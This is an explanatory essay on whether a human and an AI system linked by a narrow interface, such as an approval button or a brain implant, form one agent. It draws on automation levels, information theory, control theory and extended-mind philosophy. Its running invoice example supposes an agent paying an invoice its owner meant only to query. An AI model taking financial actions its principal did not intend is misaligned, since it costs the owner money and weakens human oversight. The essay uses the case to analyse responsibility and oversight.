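# Can a human and an AI system joined by a narrow interface be treated as one agent?

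## What does it mean to call a human and an AI system one agent?

A human-AI pair is one person and one AI system acting on a shared task. A manager who approves a payment that a program has prepared belongs to such a pair, and so does a patient who moves a cursor through a brain implant. Each member may know and compute a great deal, but they share only a little of it, through a typed line, a tap on a button or a weak signal from a few electrodes. Whether such a pair counts as one agent or two is a question in the philosophy of action, safety engineering and law, and "agent" means something different in each field.

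Suppose the owner of a small firm has a software agent, a program that can take actions for her, handle her invoices. It can do eight things with an invoice: pay it, pay part of it, schedule it for later, query it with the supplier, dispute it, forward it to the accountant, file it or delete it. She wants one of the eight for each invoice, but the agent isn't told in advance which. It proposes one task at a time on her phone, she answers yes or no, and it acts once she says yes. One morning she wants to query an invoice, but the agent pays it.

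Who paid? She may have thought the proposal "Settle this with the supplier?" meant a conversation. The screen may have changed as she tapped, so that her no to one proposal went through as a yes to the next. Or she may have stopped reading because the last forty proposals had been right. In each case, her action and the program's together caused the payment, and neither would have been enough alone.

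### The members and the channel between them

Computer scientists commonly define an agent as any entity that couples perception, reasoning and acting, a definition that *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) takes from Poole and Mackworth. Some writers set a threshold. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists five elements and counts a system as an agent only if it has all of them. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) prefer a profile of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees. These are representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, attaching expected values to its options, choosing among them, planning and monitoring itself, learning from surprises, and doing all this independently of outside control. On their account, a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent with low levels of these capacities.

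The last capacity, autonomy, depends on where one draws the boundary. Taken alone, the invoice program has little autonomy, because it does nothing until someone outside it says yes. If the boundary includes both the program and its owner, her yes is a step in the pair's own decision rather than outside control. Chai and Railton leave room for this in a footnote, where they remark that an organized group may consist of agents and also be capable of agency itself. Their definition does not exclude a group as minimal as an owner and her invoice program.

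The interface is the channel through which the human and the AI system exchange information. Its bandwidth is the rate, in bits per second, at which it carries information that makes a difference to the task. Identifying one of eight equally likely tasks takes three bits, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 cases. A single answer carries at most one bit, and the owner's first answer carries less, because she will probably say no, which rules out only one of the eight tasks. How hard she presses the button adds no bandwidth unless the program uses it. The program can send her much more information than she sends it, such as the invoice and the supplier's whole history.

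Latency is the delay between an event or signal on one side of the interface and its effect on the other. If a payment clears in one second and her "cancel" takes four to get through, she can't stop the payment. Interface reliability is how often a message from one side arrives and the other side understands it as intended. The misread "settle" was a failure of reliability even though every character arrived intact.

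### From symbiosis to software agents

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider compared the partnership he foresaw between people and computers to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live and reproduce without the other. He placed symbiosis between two existing kinds of system. In the first, which J. D. North had called the "mechanically extended man", the operator supplied the initiative and direction, and the machine only extended his arm or eye. In the second, designers had aimed for full automation, and people did whatever had proved impossible to automate. Licklider expected that in a symbiotic partnership people would set the goals ("at least in the early years"), frame hypotheses and judge results, while the computer did the routine work between decisions. He admitted that his evidence was slight. It came from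 a log of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think.

Licklider also foresaw the difficulty in the invoice case. He expected that if the person and the computer both found relevant precedents, and the computer then suggested what the person was already inclined to do, nobody could neatly separate their contributions. Still, symbionts are two organisms, so his word "symbiosis" describes a close partnership more naturally than a single agent.

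Much of his paper concerns the interface. He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices", and later measurements of human output have confirmed this. He complained that most computers of his day had nothing better than an electric typewriter for two-way communication. He also noticed that people give computers the steps to follow, but give one another a goal.

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a chess match against Veselin Topalov in which each player could consult a computer, and players came to call such human-computer teams centaurs. Licklider also wanted people to be able to instruct computers by stating goals, as they now do with software agents. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes ways of instructing a system by "granularity of control". An operator may program every parameter, pick a preset routine from a playbook,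 or state only a high-level goal. Someone who states only a goal sends very little through the interface, and the machine has to supply the rest. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* presents today's agents as a return to Licklider's vision, but they depart from it in one respect. He imagined two partners sketching graphs on the same surface and correcting each other as they went, while many people now give an agent one line of text and come back later for the result.

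### Arrangements and levels of automation

People and machines can share a task in several ways. Software is a tool when it only follows a person's directions or makes suggestions for her to act on. A human is in the loop when the machine cannot act until a person decides or approves, and on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A centaur is a human-machine pair that makes decisions together. Usage varies, and *Beyond Levels of Automation* reserves "in the loop" for a person who actively engages with the system and directly controls it, which hardly fits an owner who only approves actions on her phone.

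Engineers have a finer scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator on the surface might share control of an underwater vehicle with a computer, and set out ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the levels in 2000, in the short form that most later writers use. Applied to the invoices, the ladder looks like this:

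| Level | What the program does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the owner does everything herself | No automation |
| 2–4 | Lists all eight tasks, narrows them to a few, or suggests one; she carries it out | Tool |
| 5 | Proposes one task and carries it out if she approves | Human in the loop |
| 6 | Announces one task and carries it out unless she vetoes it in time | Human on the loop |
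| 7–9 | Acts first, then informs her always, only if she asks, or only if it decides to | Human on the loop, if she learns of it in time to intervene |
| 10 | Acts and ignores her | Neither |

The invoice agent sits at level 5. At level 6, the owner's silence counts as approval, and latency starts to matter a great deal. A centaur has no fixed level. The program might point out that a supplier has billed twice, the owner might remember a phone call about it, and they agree on a query together. *Position* (2026) recommends something close to this for AI agents in scientific teams, with people able to step in throughout the work instead of only reviewing results or approving at fixed points.

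Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added that a task has four stages, each with its own level of automation: taking in information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. This matters for the question of who paid, because the owner takes part only in the choosing stage. The program has already read the invoice, decided which facts bear on it and picked the one option she sees, so it has largely shaped the decision she approves.

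According to the National Academies' summary, critics of levels complain, among other things, that the scales lack a scientific basis and treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. Kaber and Endsley reply that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and can change from moment to moment. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, makes the more basic objection that a single scale implies every gain in automation costs the person some control. He proposes two separate scales, so that a design can score high on both. An invoice program that acted at once but let the owner preview and reverse any of the eight tasks would be more automatic than the present one and would arguably leave her more in charge. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) still uses a single scale, sorting conversations into five steps from AI alone to continuous human involvement.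 Its middle step, "equal partnership", requires that the two together outperform either alone, but that result gives little indication of who was in control.

### Three senses of "one agent"

Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that the ethicist Dominic Martin, at a symposium in May 2026, advised his colleagues to begin with the normative question at stake, such as responsibility or governance, before asking whether a machine is truly conscious or sentient. The advice works well for human-AI pairs, because people who ask whether a pair is one agent usually want to know one of three things.

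For someone who wants to predict what a human and an AI system will do together, the pair is one agent in the single-model sense if one set of beliefs and goals describes and predicts its behaviour well. For someone who wants to certify the pair, it is one agent in the safety-unit sense if an assessor can judge its safety without assessing each member separately. For someone who wants to know whom to hold to account when something has gone wrong, it is one agent in the responsibility sense if the pair itself can be blamed or held liable, beyond any blame or liability its members bear.

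A pair can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Imagine that after a year the invoice agent proposes the right task first in 98 cases out of 100, and the owner says yes. Her suppliers can predict the firm well by imagining a single bookkeeper who pays regulars promptly and queries anything unusual. But an auditor needs to know how often she would catch an expensive wrong proposal, and a thousand invoices contain only about twenty wrong first proposals, too few to show this reliably. If she approves out of habit, the record will look the same until she approves an expensive mistake. The auditor therefore has to assess the two separately, slipping her some wrong proposals to see what she does and running the program without her to see how it fails. And if the supplier keeps the money, nobody can recover it from the pair, because the pair has no bank account apart from hers.

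A human and an AI system can also be assessed as one unit without sharing a single set of beliefs and goals. The National Academies describe a system in US Air Force fighters that takes over the controls when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. At that moment, the pilot's commands conflict with the system's, so no single set of beliefs and goals fits both. Yet a long enough record of flights could show whether the pilot and system together hit the ground less often, without anyone assessing them separately. The system has saved lives but may also make pilots complacent, and the flight record would include the effects of any such complacency, which a test of the software alone would miss. Being one agent in the responsibility sense doesn't require a single set of beliefs and goals either, since a company can owe damages even if its directors agree on nothing.

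Several research programmes treat the pair as a unit in some respect without calling it one agent. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) describe person and machine as sharing a control loop in which they take in the state of the task, compare it with a desired state, and act to close the gap. The two may use different standards for that comparison as long as the standards do not contradict each other on key aims. This condition is a plausible minimum for the single-model sense, though Schrills and Franke offer their model as a design aid that still needs validation. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) proposes that safety benchmarks measure the joint reliability of human and AI, because two parties that err in different ways can catch each other's mistakes. However, checking whether they err differently requires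 a record of each one's errors, so the proposal does not treat the pair as one agent in the safety-unit sense. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) describes a "joint cognitive system" made up of two cognitive agents.

Facal reports that, at the same symposium, Anandi Hattiangadi argued that large language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and are not agents in any meaningful sense, and Xabier Barandiaran described current AI as intelligence without agency. If they are right, the invoice pair consists of one agent and a machine. That matters a lot for the responsibility sense but much less for the other two, because we can predict or test a person together with her equipment, whatever the equipment is.

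### Four kinds of responsibility

"The owner was responsible for the payment" can mean four things. One is role responsibility, a duty that comes with a position. Checking payments was the owner's job before anything went wrong. A program can have a role in a looser sense. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a "mandate" is an authorization that states what an agent may do on someone's behalf, and that person can revoke it.

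Causal responsibility is how much difference a party's contribution made to the outcome, regardless of blame, so even a dropped connection can have it. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise, and it usually depends on what someone knew and could control. Legal responsibility is whatever a legal system makes someone answer for, through compensation or punishment. It can fall on people who did nothing blameworthy, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

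If the screen changed just as the owner tapped it, she helped cause the payment, and it was her job to prevent it. Few people would blame her, but her bank might still hold her to the payment. If she had instead stopped reading the proposals, she would have contributed the same single tap, but blaming her would be easier to justify.

A human and an AI system are one agent in the responsibility sense only if some responsibility falls on the pair itself, beyond a fair division among the owner, the program and its maker. People often look for a shared intention before they say that a human group did something. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for liability when AI agents cause harm, compares human-AI interaction with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared cooperative activity, in which each participant intends that they act together and each knows this of the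 other. The paper argues that current AI systems form no such intentions and cannot take part in such common knowledge. Instead, they produce a "functional illusion" of joint activity, in which the user believes that she and the agent have a plan, while the agent executes a computation that may not match what she wants.

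## How much can a person convey and control through a narrow interface?

When Licklider called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", he was using the vocabulary of information theory, which Claude Shannon had founded in 1948. With this theory, we can calculate how much information the owner of the invoice program can send it through her button. If we add some control theory, we can also calculate how much of the program's behaviour she can steer.

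### What an approval button carries

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. If the variable takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. This gives the three bits already counted for the eight equally likely tasks, and one bit for an answer equally likely to be yes or no. If the owner says yes 98 times in 100, the entropy of her answer is only 0.14 bits.

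Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the answer the owner means to give and Y the answer the program receives. Then I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about her answer before the program receives anything and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. I(X;Y) equals H(X) if the line is perfect and falls to zero if noise makes Y independent of X. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information a sender can achieve by varying how often she uses each symbol. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* restates Shannon's definition, dividing this maximum by the time each symbol takes to get a rate in bits per second.

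Suppose the owner's answer arrives correctly 90 per cent of the time and otherwise turns into its opposite, because the screen changed or her thumb slipped. With yes and no equally likely, her answer starts with one bit of entropy. The uncertainty that remains is the entropy of a 10 per cent chance of error:

H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

Each tap therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. This is also the button's capacity, because a tap carries the most information when both answers are equally likely. At one answer every 30 seconds, the rate is 0.018 bits per second, so picking one of eight tasks would take nearly three minutes.

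In practice she conveys even less, because the program learns less from her approval as its proposals improve. Once she wants to say yes 98 times in 100, the same noisy button carries about 0.05 bits per answer, less than a tenth of its capacity. About five in six of the refusals that reach the program are then slips.

Shannon proved that a sender who encodes her messages well can make errors as rare as she likes at any rate below capacity. The simplest code is repetition. If the owner answers each question three times and the program uses the majority answer, the error rate drops from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, but each decision takes three times as long. Better codes waste less capacity but delay the result because they spread a message over many taps. Repetition also helps only if the errors are independent, and an owner who misunderstands the word "settle" will make the same mistake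 all three times.

### How fast people are

Without the button, the owner herself would be the limit. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements from most of a century and concluded that people process about 10 bits a second, whatever they are doing. They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, treating two actions as different only if the difference matters to the task. An advanced typist makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, rather than the five or six it would carry if dozens of keys were equally likely. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down drastically when they have to copy random letters.

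| Activity | How Zheng and Meister compute the rate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 2 words a second × 5 characters × 1 bit | 10 |
| Narrating in English | 160 words a minute, converted in the same way | 13 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits (about 2⁶⁵ possible cubes) in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits (about 2²²⁶ possible orders) in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
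| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |

The cube is the most informative case because it separates looking from moving. Blindfolded solvers tend to divide their time about equally between studying the cube and turning it. If slow fingers were holding them back, they would spend far longer turning it than studying it.

The survey's figure of "about 10" bits a second is only an order of magnitude. The same survey lists 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech, a figure from a 2019 study of 17 languages by Coupé and colleagues. The speech figure is three times the narration figure in the table, largely because Coupé and colleagues measured how unpredictable each syllable is given the one before it. The narration figure uses Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, which allows for everything a reader can guess from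 a longer stretch of text. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Matt Angle, who heads the brain-implant company Paradromics, summarises the survey as showing a bottleneck below 50 bits a second.

People are also slow at taking in information. Zheng and Meister estimate that the cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, but that behaviour uses only about one bit in every hundred million that the senses gather. The invoice program can show the owner a supplier's whole history. At the survey's reading rates, and assuming one bit per character, she can read perhaps 170 to 270 words of it in the 30 seconds before she answers, and the rest can't affect her answer.

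### How researchers score brain implants

A brain-computer interface, or BCI, turns recorded brain activity into commands. Researchers who test one have to decide what a mistake costs. One common formula, which *Exploring Combinations of Different Color and Facial Expression Stimuli for Gaze-Independent BCIs* takes from Wolpaw and colleagues, generalises the button calculation. A user who picks among N targets and hits the right one with probability P conveys

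B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)] bits per selection.

With N = 2 and P = 0.9, this gives the button's 0.53 bits. Cursor tests usually follow a stricter rule:

bit rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / time

The rule subtracts wrong selections because a user who types a wrong letter needs another selection to delete it, and it uses N − 1 because one target has to serve as the delete key. If the owner's eight tasks were targets on a screen and she hit one correct target every second, she would score log₂7, or 2.8 bits a second. With ten right selections and two wrong ones in twelve seconds, she would score 1.9.

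In *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, three participants steered a cursor over a 6 × 6 grid and averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits a second. The fastest reached 4.2 on a 9 × 9 grid, where targets are harder to hit but each correct selection conveys more information. He also copied out text at 39 correct characters a minute. If each character of English carries one bit, that is 0.65 bits a second, less than a fifth of his rate on the 6 × 6 grid. The rate is lower because the grid targets were random, while much of English text is predictable from context. The researchers deliberately left out word-completion software, which could have exploited that predictability.

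On 1 October 2026, the brain implant company Neuralink published new results from its clinical trials, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* (2026). Chip.pl reports that one participant scored 11.32 bits a second, up from the company's previous record of 10.39. It also warns that the figure is the company's own and that laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting. Participants earn the score by clicking targets on a grid in a game. According to Neuralink's *Play Webgrid*, the score depends on the net number of correct targets per minute, the size of the grid and the number of click types. On a 35 × 35 grid with one click type, the usual formula gives 10.3 bits per correct target, so 11.32 bits a second would take about 66 net correct clicks a minute.

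Neuralink adds that this exceeds the performance of most able-bodied people. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports a lower rate for people using an ordinary mouse, 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the study counts bits differently from Neuralink. It scores each movement by its difficulty, which depends on the target's distance and width.

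Comparing a cursor with speech is harder still. Neuralink also reported that one participant in a speech trial reached 75 words a minute with 5.8 per cent errors, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). Using the same conversion as for the typist's words, that is about 6 bits a second, little more than half the cursor record. Yet anyone who wanted to hold a conversation would choose the speech implant. Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues make this point in *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* (2025). Their participant averaged 2.90 bits a second with a cursor, but they note that speech interfaces far outperform cursors for communication.

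*Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, by Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, reports much higher rates for Paradromics' implant, averaging 201.9 and 230.1 bits a second in two sheep. The researchers played short tones to the animals, recorded activity in the auditory cortex and trained a neural network to identify each tone from the recordings. In preliminary sessions, the rate peaked with tones of about ten milliseconds. At that pace, 200 bits a second is about two bits per tone.

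The sheep did not have to choose, intend or confirm anything. Perkins and colleagues picked the task because sounds can change fast enough that the stimulus does not limit the result. Their experiment is therefore good evidence of how much the electrodes and decoder can pick up, but no evidence of how fast a person could express herself through them. Paradromics' *Think Fast* nevertheless describes the company's implant as "over 20 times faster" than the first reported results of systems like Neuralink's.

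### Would a wider channel raise human output in proportion?

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) separates three things that people call bandwidth. Interface capacity is how much neural activity a device can record, and it grows with the number of electrodes and their resolution. Decodable neural states are those that software can tell apart in the recording. User-confirmed content is what the user selects, recognises as her own and authorises as an expression. Each stage carries less information than the one before. Singer-Clark and colleagues recorded 7.7 million voltage readings a second (256 electrodes, each sampled 30,000 times a second), while their participant's clicks conveyed 2.9 bits a second.

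Most of that loss is noise or activity unrelated to the task. But even a perfect decoder might pick up things the user didn't want to convey, such as a word she was reading silently, an insult she had thought of and suppressed, or a movement she had prepared and then cancelled. Transmitting these would send more bits without conveying any more of what she meant. The sheep experiment measured decodable states, while Neuralink's cursor score counts selections that a person makes on purpose.

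Musk does not make these distinctions in his forecasts. El Español reports that in October 2026 he wrote that the implant's output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Earlier, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he had spoken of 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit within five years. Such forecasts, like the hope of a symbiosis with AI, rest on the assumption that meaningful human output grows with an interface's capacity. Jiang calls this assumption the "BCI I/O myth".

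If a person forms task-relevant choices at r bits a second and the interface can carry C bits a second, information theory implies that she can convey no more than the smaller of the two. Increasing C therefore helps only while it is smaller than r. With the approval button, C is 0.018 and r is around 10, so a better interface could let the owner convey more than 500 times as much, and a keyboard could provide most of that gain. For someone who can neither move nor speak, C may be close to zero, and the first few bits a second make a large difference. Increasing the capacity of an implant that already carries 10 bits a second would help much only if r is well above 10.

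Jiang grants that the existing estimates come from people acting through natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings remains possible, but the evidence so far is against a very fast one. People studying a cube or a pack of cards hardly need to move, yet they take in information at about the same rate as a typist produces it. Extra electrodes also don't seem to help in proportion to their number. Most of the information that drove the cursor for Singer-Clark's participant came from one of his four electrode arrays, though this may reflect where the surgeons placed them. Jiang expects large gains at first, as devices bypass damaged nerves and make fewer errors, and then strongly diminishing returns. According to Jiang, Zheng and Meister half-jokingly predict that someone using a Neuralink implant with a huge number of channels may communicate about as fast as someone on the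 phone.

The higher figures in the survey are compatible with a gain of three or four times over typing. A megabit a second would require a person to make choices a hundred thousand times faster than a typist does.

### Control and the data-rate theorem

Controlling something is harder than telling someone what one wants, because the thing keeps changing while the message travels. The law of requisite variety, stated by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby in 1956, sets a basic limit on any regulator meant to hold an outcome steady against disturbances. Suppose that, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If there are D possible disturbances and the regulator has R responses, it cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. Measured in bits, the remaining variety is at least log₂D − log₂R.

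Suppose eight different things can go wrong with an invoice, and each needs its own remedy. An owner who can only answer yes or no to one fixed proposal has two responses, so at least four outcomes remain possible. She presumably wants only one of them, and to be sure of getting it she needs eight responses, or three bits.

Ashby's law leaves out time, which the data-rate theorem brings in. Control theorists, among them Nair and Evans and Tatikonda and Mitter, established it in the years around 2000. Take a system whose error at step t is x(t), and let

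x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t),

where u(t) is the controller's correction. If |a| is less than 1, the error dies away by itself. If |a| is greater than 1, the error grows, and the controller can stabilise the system only if it receives more than log₂|a| bits per step.

If the controller knows only that the error lies in an interval of length L, then one step later the system has stretched that interval to |a|L. The correction shifts the interval but cannot shorten it. From a message of R bits, the controller can learn which of 2ᴿ equal parts contains the error, which leaves an interval of length |a|L/2ᴿ. This is shorter than L only if 2ᴿ is greater than |a|, that is, if R is greater than log₂|a|.

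Now suppose the error doubles every tenth of a second, as the tilt of an unstable machine might. Then a = 2 and log₂2 = 1, so the controller needs more than one bit per step, or more than 10 bits a second. In general, the channel must carry more bits per second than the number of times the error doubles per second. A person working at 10 bits a second would narrowly fail to stabilise this machine, even if she did nothing else and the interface added no mistakes. Through the approval button, she could stabilise only a system whose error took longer than about 57 seconds to double.

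Even this is optimistic for the button, because the argument assumes every bit arrives intact. Sahai and Mitter showed in 2006 that a noisy channel with enough Shannon capacity may still fail to stabilize a system. Codes that approach capacity spread each message over many symbols, and the error keeps growing while the message is being sent.

Latency also makes control harder. A fixed delay doesn't change the minimum rate in the simple equation, because a controller who knows a can predict the effects of her earlier corrections. But she can't anticipate a new disturbance, which grows until her response takes effect. If errors double every tenth of a second and the delay is 0.3 seconds, each disturbance reaches eight times its original size before her response takes effect. If the machine falls over when a disturbance reaches five times its original size, more bandwidth can't prevent the fall.

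However, an interface can sometimes use extra bandwidth to shorten its delay. Perkins and colleagues obtained over 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds between neural activity and decoded output, and over 100 bits a second with a delay of 6 milliseconds. An implant with spare capacity could therefore react faster or make fewer errors, even if its user never conveyed more than 10 bits a second.

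People add delays of their own. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts Hick's 1952 finding that reaction time increases linearly with the logarithm of the number of options. If the owner had more commands to choose from, she could say more with each one, but she would take longer to choose.

### Choosing among things the machine can already do

Paradromics puts the requirement for coordinating the joints at 465 bits a second, more than forty times the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister give for behaviour as a whole. Jiang argues that the two figures apply to different levels of control. When someone solving a Rubik's cube decides to make a certain turn, only that decision counts towards the 10 bits a second. Practised movements, the spinal cord, the sense of touch and the mechanics of the cube handle the rest.

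A machine can do the same kind of work as the spinal cord. Selecting one of M behaviours takes log₂M bits, however complicated the behaviours are. If a walking robot corrects its own balance with sensors that deliver thousands of bits a second, the information that the data-rate theorem requires flows inside the robot. The person who chooses its direction only has to send enough bits to keep up with changes in her goal and with errors the robot fails to correct. The invoice program can turn three bits from its owner into a week of correspondence with a supplier. According to El Español, Neuralink's engineers built a function that lets a user of their implant call up an agent based on Grok, Musk's AI model, and give it a task without using hands or voice.

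Ashby's law still applies, but to the person and the machine together. The pair needs enough responses to deal with whatever may go wrong, and the machine can supply nearly all of them.

This leaves much that the person doesn't determine. Suppose the owner chooses "query it with the supplier" and the program writes an email of 150 words. At five characters a word and one bit a character, the email contains about 750 bits, of which her choice supplied three. The other 747 came from the program's training, its instructions, the invoice and the firm's earlier letters. She may have supplied some of these too, if she wrote the instructions or the letters. But her choice that morning would have fitted a vast number of other emails equally well. We can't tell from a count of bits whether this email carries out her intention, because she may be indifferent to 746 of the 747 bits and care a great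 deal about the one that makes the email a polite question instead of an accusation.

The number of bits in a message also doesn't measure how much depends on it. If the program is about to pay €50,000 to a fraudster, her "no" carries at most one bit but can save the whole sum, provided the program asks her before it pays and includes the suspicious detail in the couple of hundred words she has time to read.

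## Does a narrow interface make two systems rather than one?

The owner of the invoice program sends it at most 0.018 bits a second through her noisy approval button. The chips that run a large language model can read trillions of bits a second from their own memory, and billions of nerve cells signal to one another inside the owner's head. Since so little passes between the owner and the program and so much within each, one might conclude they are separate systems that occasionally exchange a message. Systems theory has a more precise version of this argument. Philosophers who believe the mind can extend beyond the body reject the argument, because they think a narrow link can be enough to make two things parts of one mind.

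### Boundaries where interaction is weak

Herbert Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example, summarised in Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, is heat flowing through an insulated building whose rooms contain cubicles. If heat crosses the thin partitions between cubicles a hundred times as easily as the walls between rooms, and temperatures within a room even out in an hour, temperatures across the building take about a hundred hours to even out. We can study each room by itself in the short run, though in the long run it depends on the other rooms, but only through an aggregate such as their average temperature.

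The owner and her program fit this description. In the 30 seconds between two taps, each works independently. Over a year, the program may adjust to her refusals, and she may learn to trust it, so that her approval rate comes to depend on its accuracy. Someone may be able to forecast the firm's payments for the year without separating the two, but would need to separate them to find out what happened to this morning's invoice.

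The philosopher John Haugeland applied similar principles to the mind. In *Mind Embodied and Embedded* (1995), he argued that mind, body and world are too closely intermingled to be distinct. He relied on three definitions, which Aizawa quotes in *Haugeland on Systems*. An interface is a point of contact where the interactions are well-defined, reliable and relatively simple. A component interacts with other components only through interfaces, and contains no interfaces at the same level. A system is a relatively self-contained composite of such components.

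In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher illustrate the idea with a university. The members of a philosophy department argue at length about whom to hire, then send the dean a short report. The department is one component, even if its offices are scattered across the campus, because its members interact intensively. The dean's office is a separate component because it receives only a simplified result. Haugeland's own example is his drive from Berkeley to San Jose. He picks the right road, stays on it and gets off at the end, and he counts the road as part of the system that gets him there.

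The approval button is about as clear an interface as Haugeland's definition allows, because it permits only two answers, each with a fixed meaning. Eight buttons, one for each task, would let the owner say more with each tap, but the interaction would be just as simple. The owner and the program are therefore two components, like the dean's office and the department, but they can still belong to one larger system, as the office and the department belong to one university.

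A faster channel would not necessarily change this. If Zheng and Meister are right that people act at about ten bits a second in any activity, a driver conveys information no faster through a steering wheel than a typist does through a keyboard. Driving differs from typing a request because the road shapes each small movement as it happens, without a fixed list of messages. According to extracts from *Having Thought*, the 1998 collection that reprints the essay, Haugeland denied that there is an interface between the mind and the fingers, partly because the nerve signals have no simple, well-defined structure. He also held that boundaries depend on what we want to explain. If an ant's path follows every detail of a beach, we have to treat the ant and the beach as a unit to understand the path, but not to understand the ant's digestion.

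Andy Clark (2007), in *Re-Inventing Ourselves*, accepts much of this but denies that interfaces have to be narrow. Computers in a grid exchange data very quickly and can work as a single resource, but they remain distinct machines because someone can unplug one at a well-defined point and plug in another. By this test, the invoice program would stay a separate component even if its link to the owner were much faster, as long as she could switch to another product. Aizawa points out that the muscles of the eye and the calf hardly interact, yet anatomists place them in one muscular system because they work in the same way and do the same kind of job. Weak interaction is therefore useful evidence of a boundary, but not proof.

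### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) start from the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Kirsh and Maglio had calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but only about 300 with the rotate button, including the time to select it. Players therefore also press the button to find out whether a shape fits. Each press conveys very little information, much like the owner's yes. Clark and Chalmers nevertheless count the rotation on the screen as part of the player's thinking. They argue that if we would call a process cognitive when it happened in the head, we should also call it cognitive when it happens outside, a claim now known as the parity principle.

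Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga wants to go too, and recalls the address. They argue that if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, Otto believed it before he opened his notebook, because the address in the notebook explains his walk in the same way that her memory explains hers.

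Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that Inga has a high-bandwidth link to her memory, while Otto has only a low-grade connection to his notebook. They answer by imagining Lucy, whose biological memory has only a low-grade link to the rest of her brain. Lucy may be slower to recall the address, but they argue that she still believes it as long as she can retrieve it without a struggle. Chalmers makes a similar point in the foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), where he says that if Clark is right, implanting his phone in his brain would only speed up the processing and free his hands.

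Clark and Chalmers use reliability, rather than Haugeland's bandwidth, to decide whether Otto and his notebook form one system. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, and automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief requires this. Adams and Maher describe these four features as high-bandwidth interaction, but they use that phrase interchangeably with "coupling", and Lucy's case shows that Clark and Chalmers were not describing bandwidth.

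The two criteria can give opposite results. Suppose an engineer repairs the approval button so that it is always available and never loses an answer. By Haugeland's definition, the button is now a better interface and marks a clearer boundary. For Clark and Chalmers, a resource that works whenever someone needs it is a better candidate for being part of that person's mind.

### A fluent but fallible assistant

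Suppose the owner carries an AI assistant on her phone and consults it all day. By Haugeland's criterion, they are still two components because they exchange text in turns, however good the conversation is. By Clark and Chalmers' criterion, the answer depends on whether she checks the assistant's replies before relying on them. If she accepts them automatically, the case for counting the assistant as part of her mind is strong, and its mistakes become her false beliefs. Clark and Chalmers accept the same result for Twin Otto, who wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so believes the museum is there. If she checks each reply first, the assistant is more like an adviser.

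The less a person checks an AI system's output, the stronger the case for treating the two as one mind. This is uncomfortable because researchers call unchecked acceptance of a machine's output automation bias.

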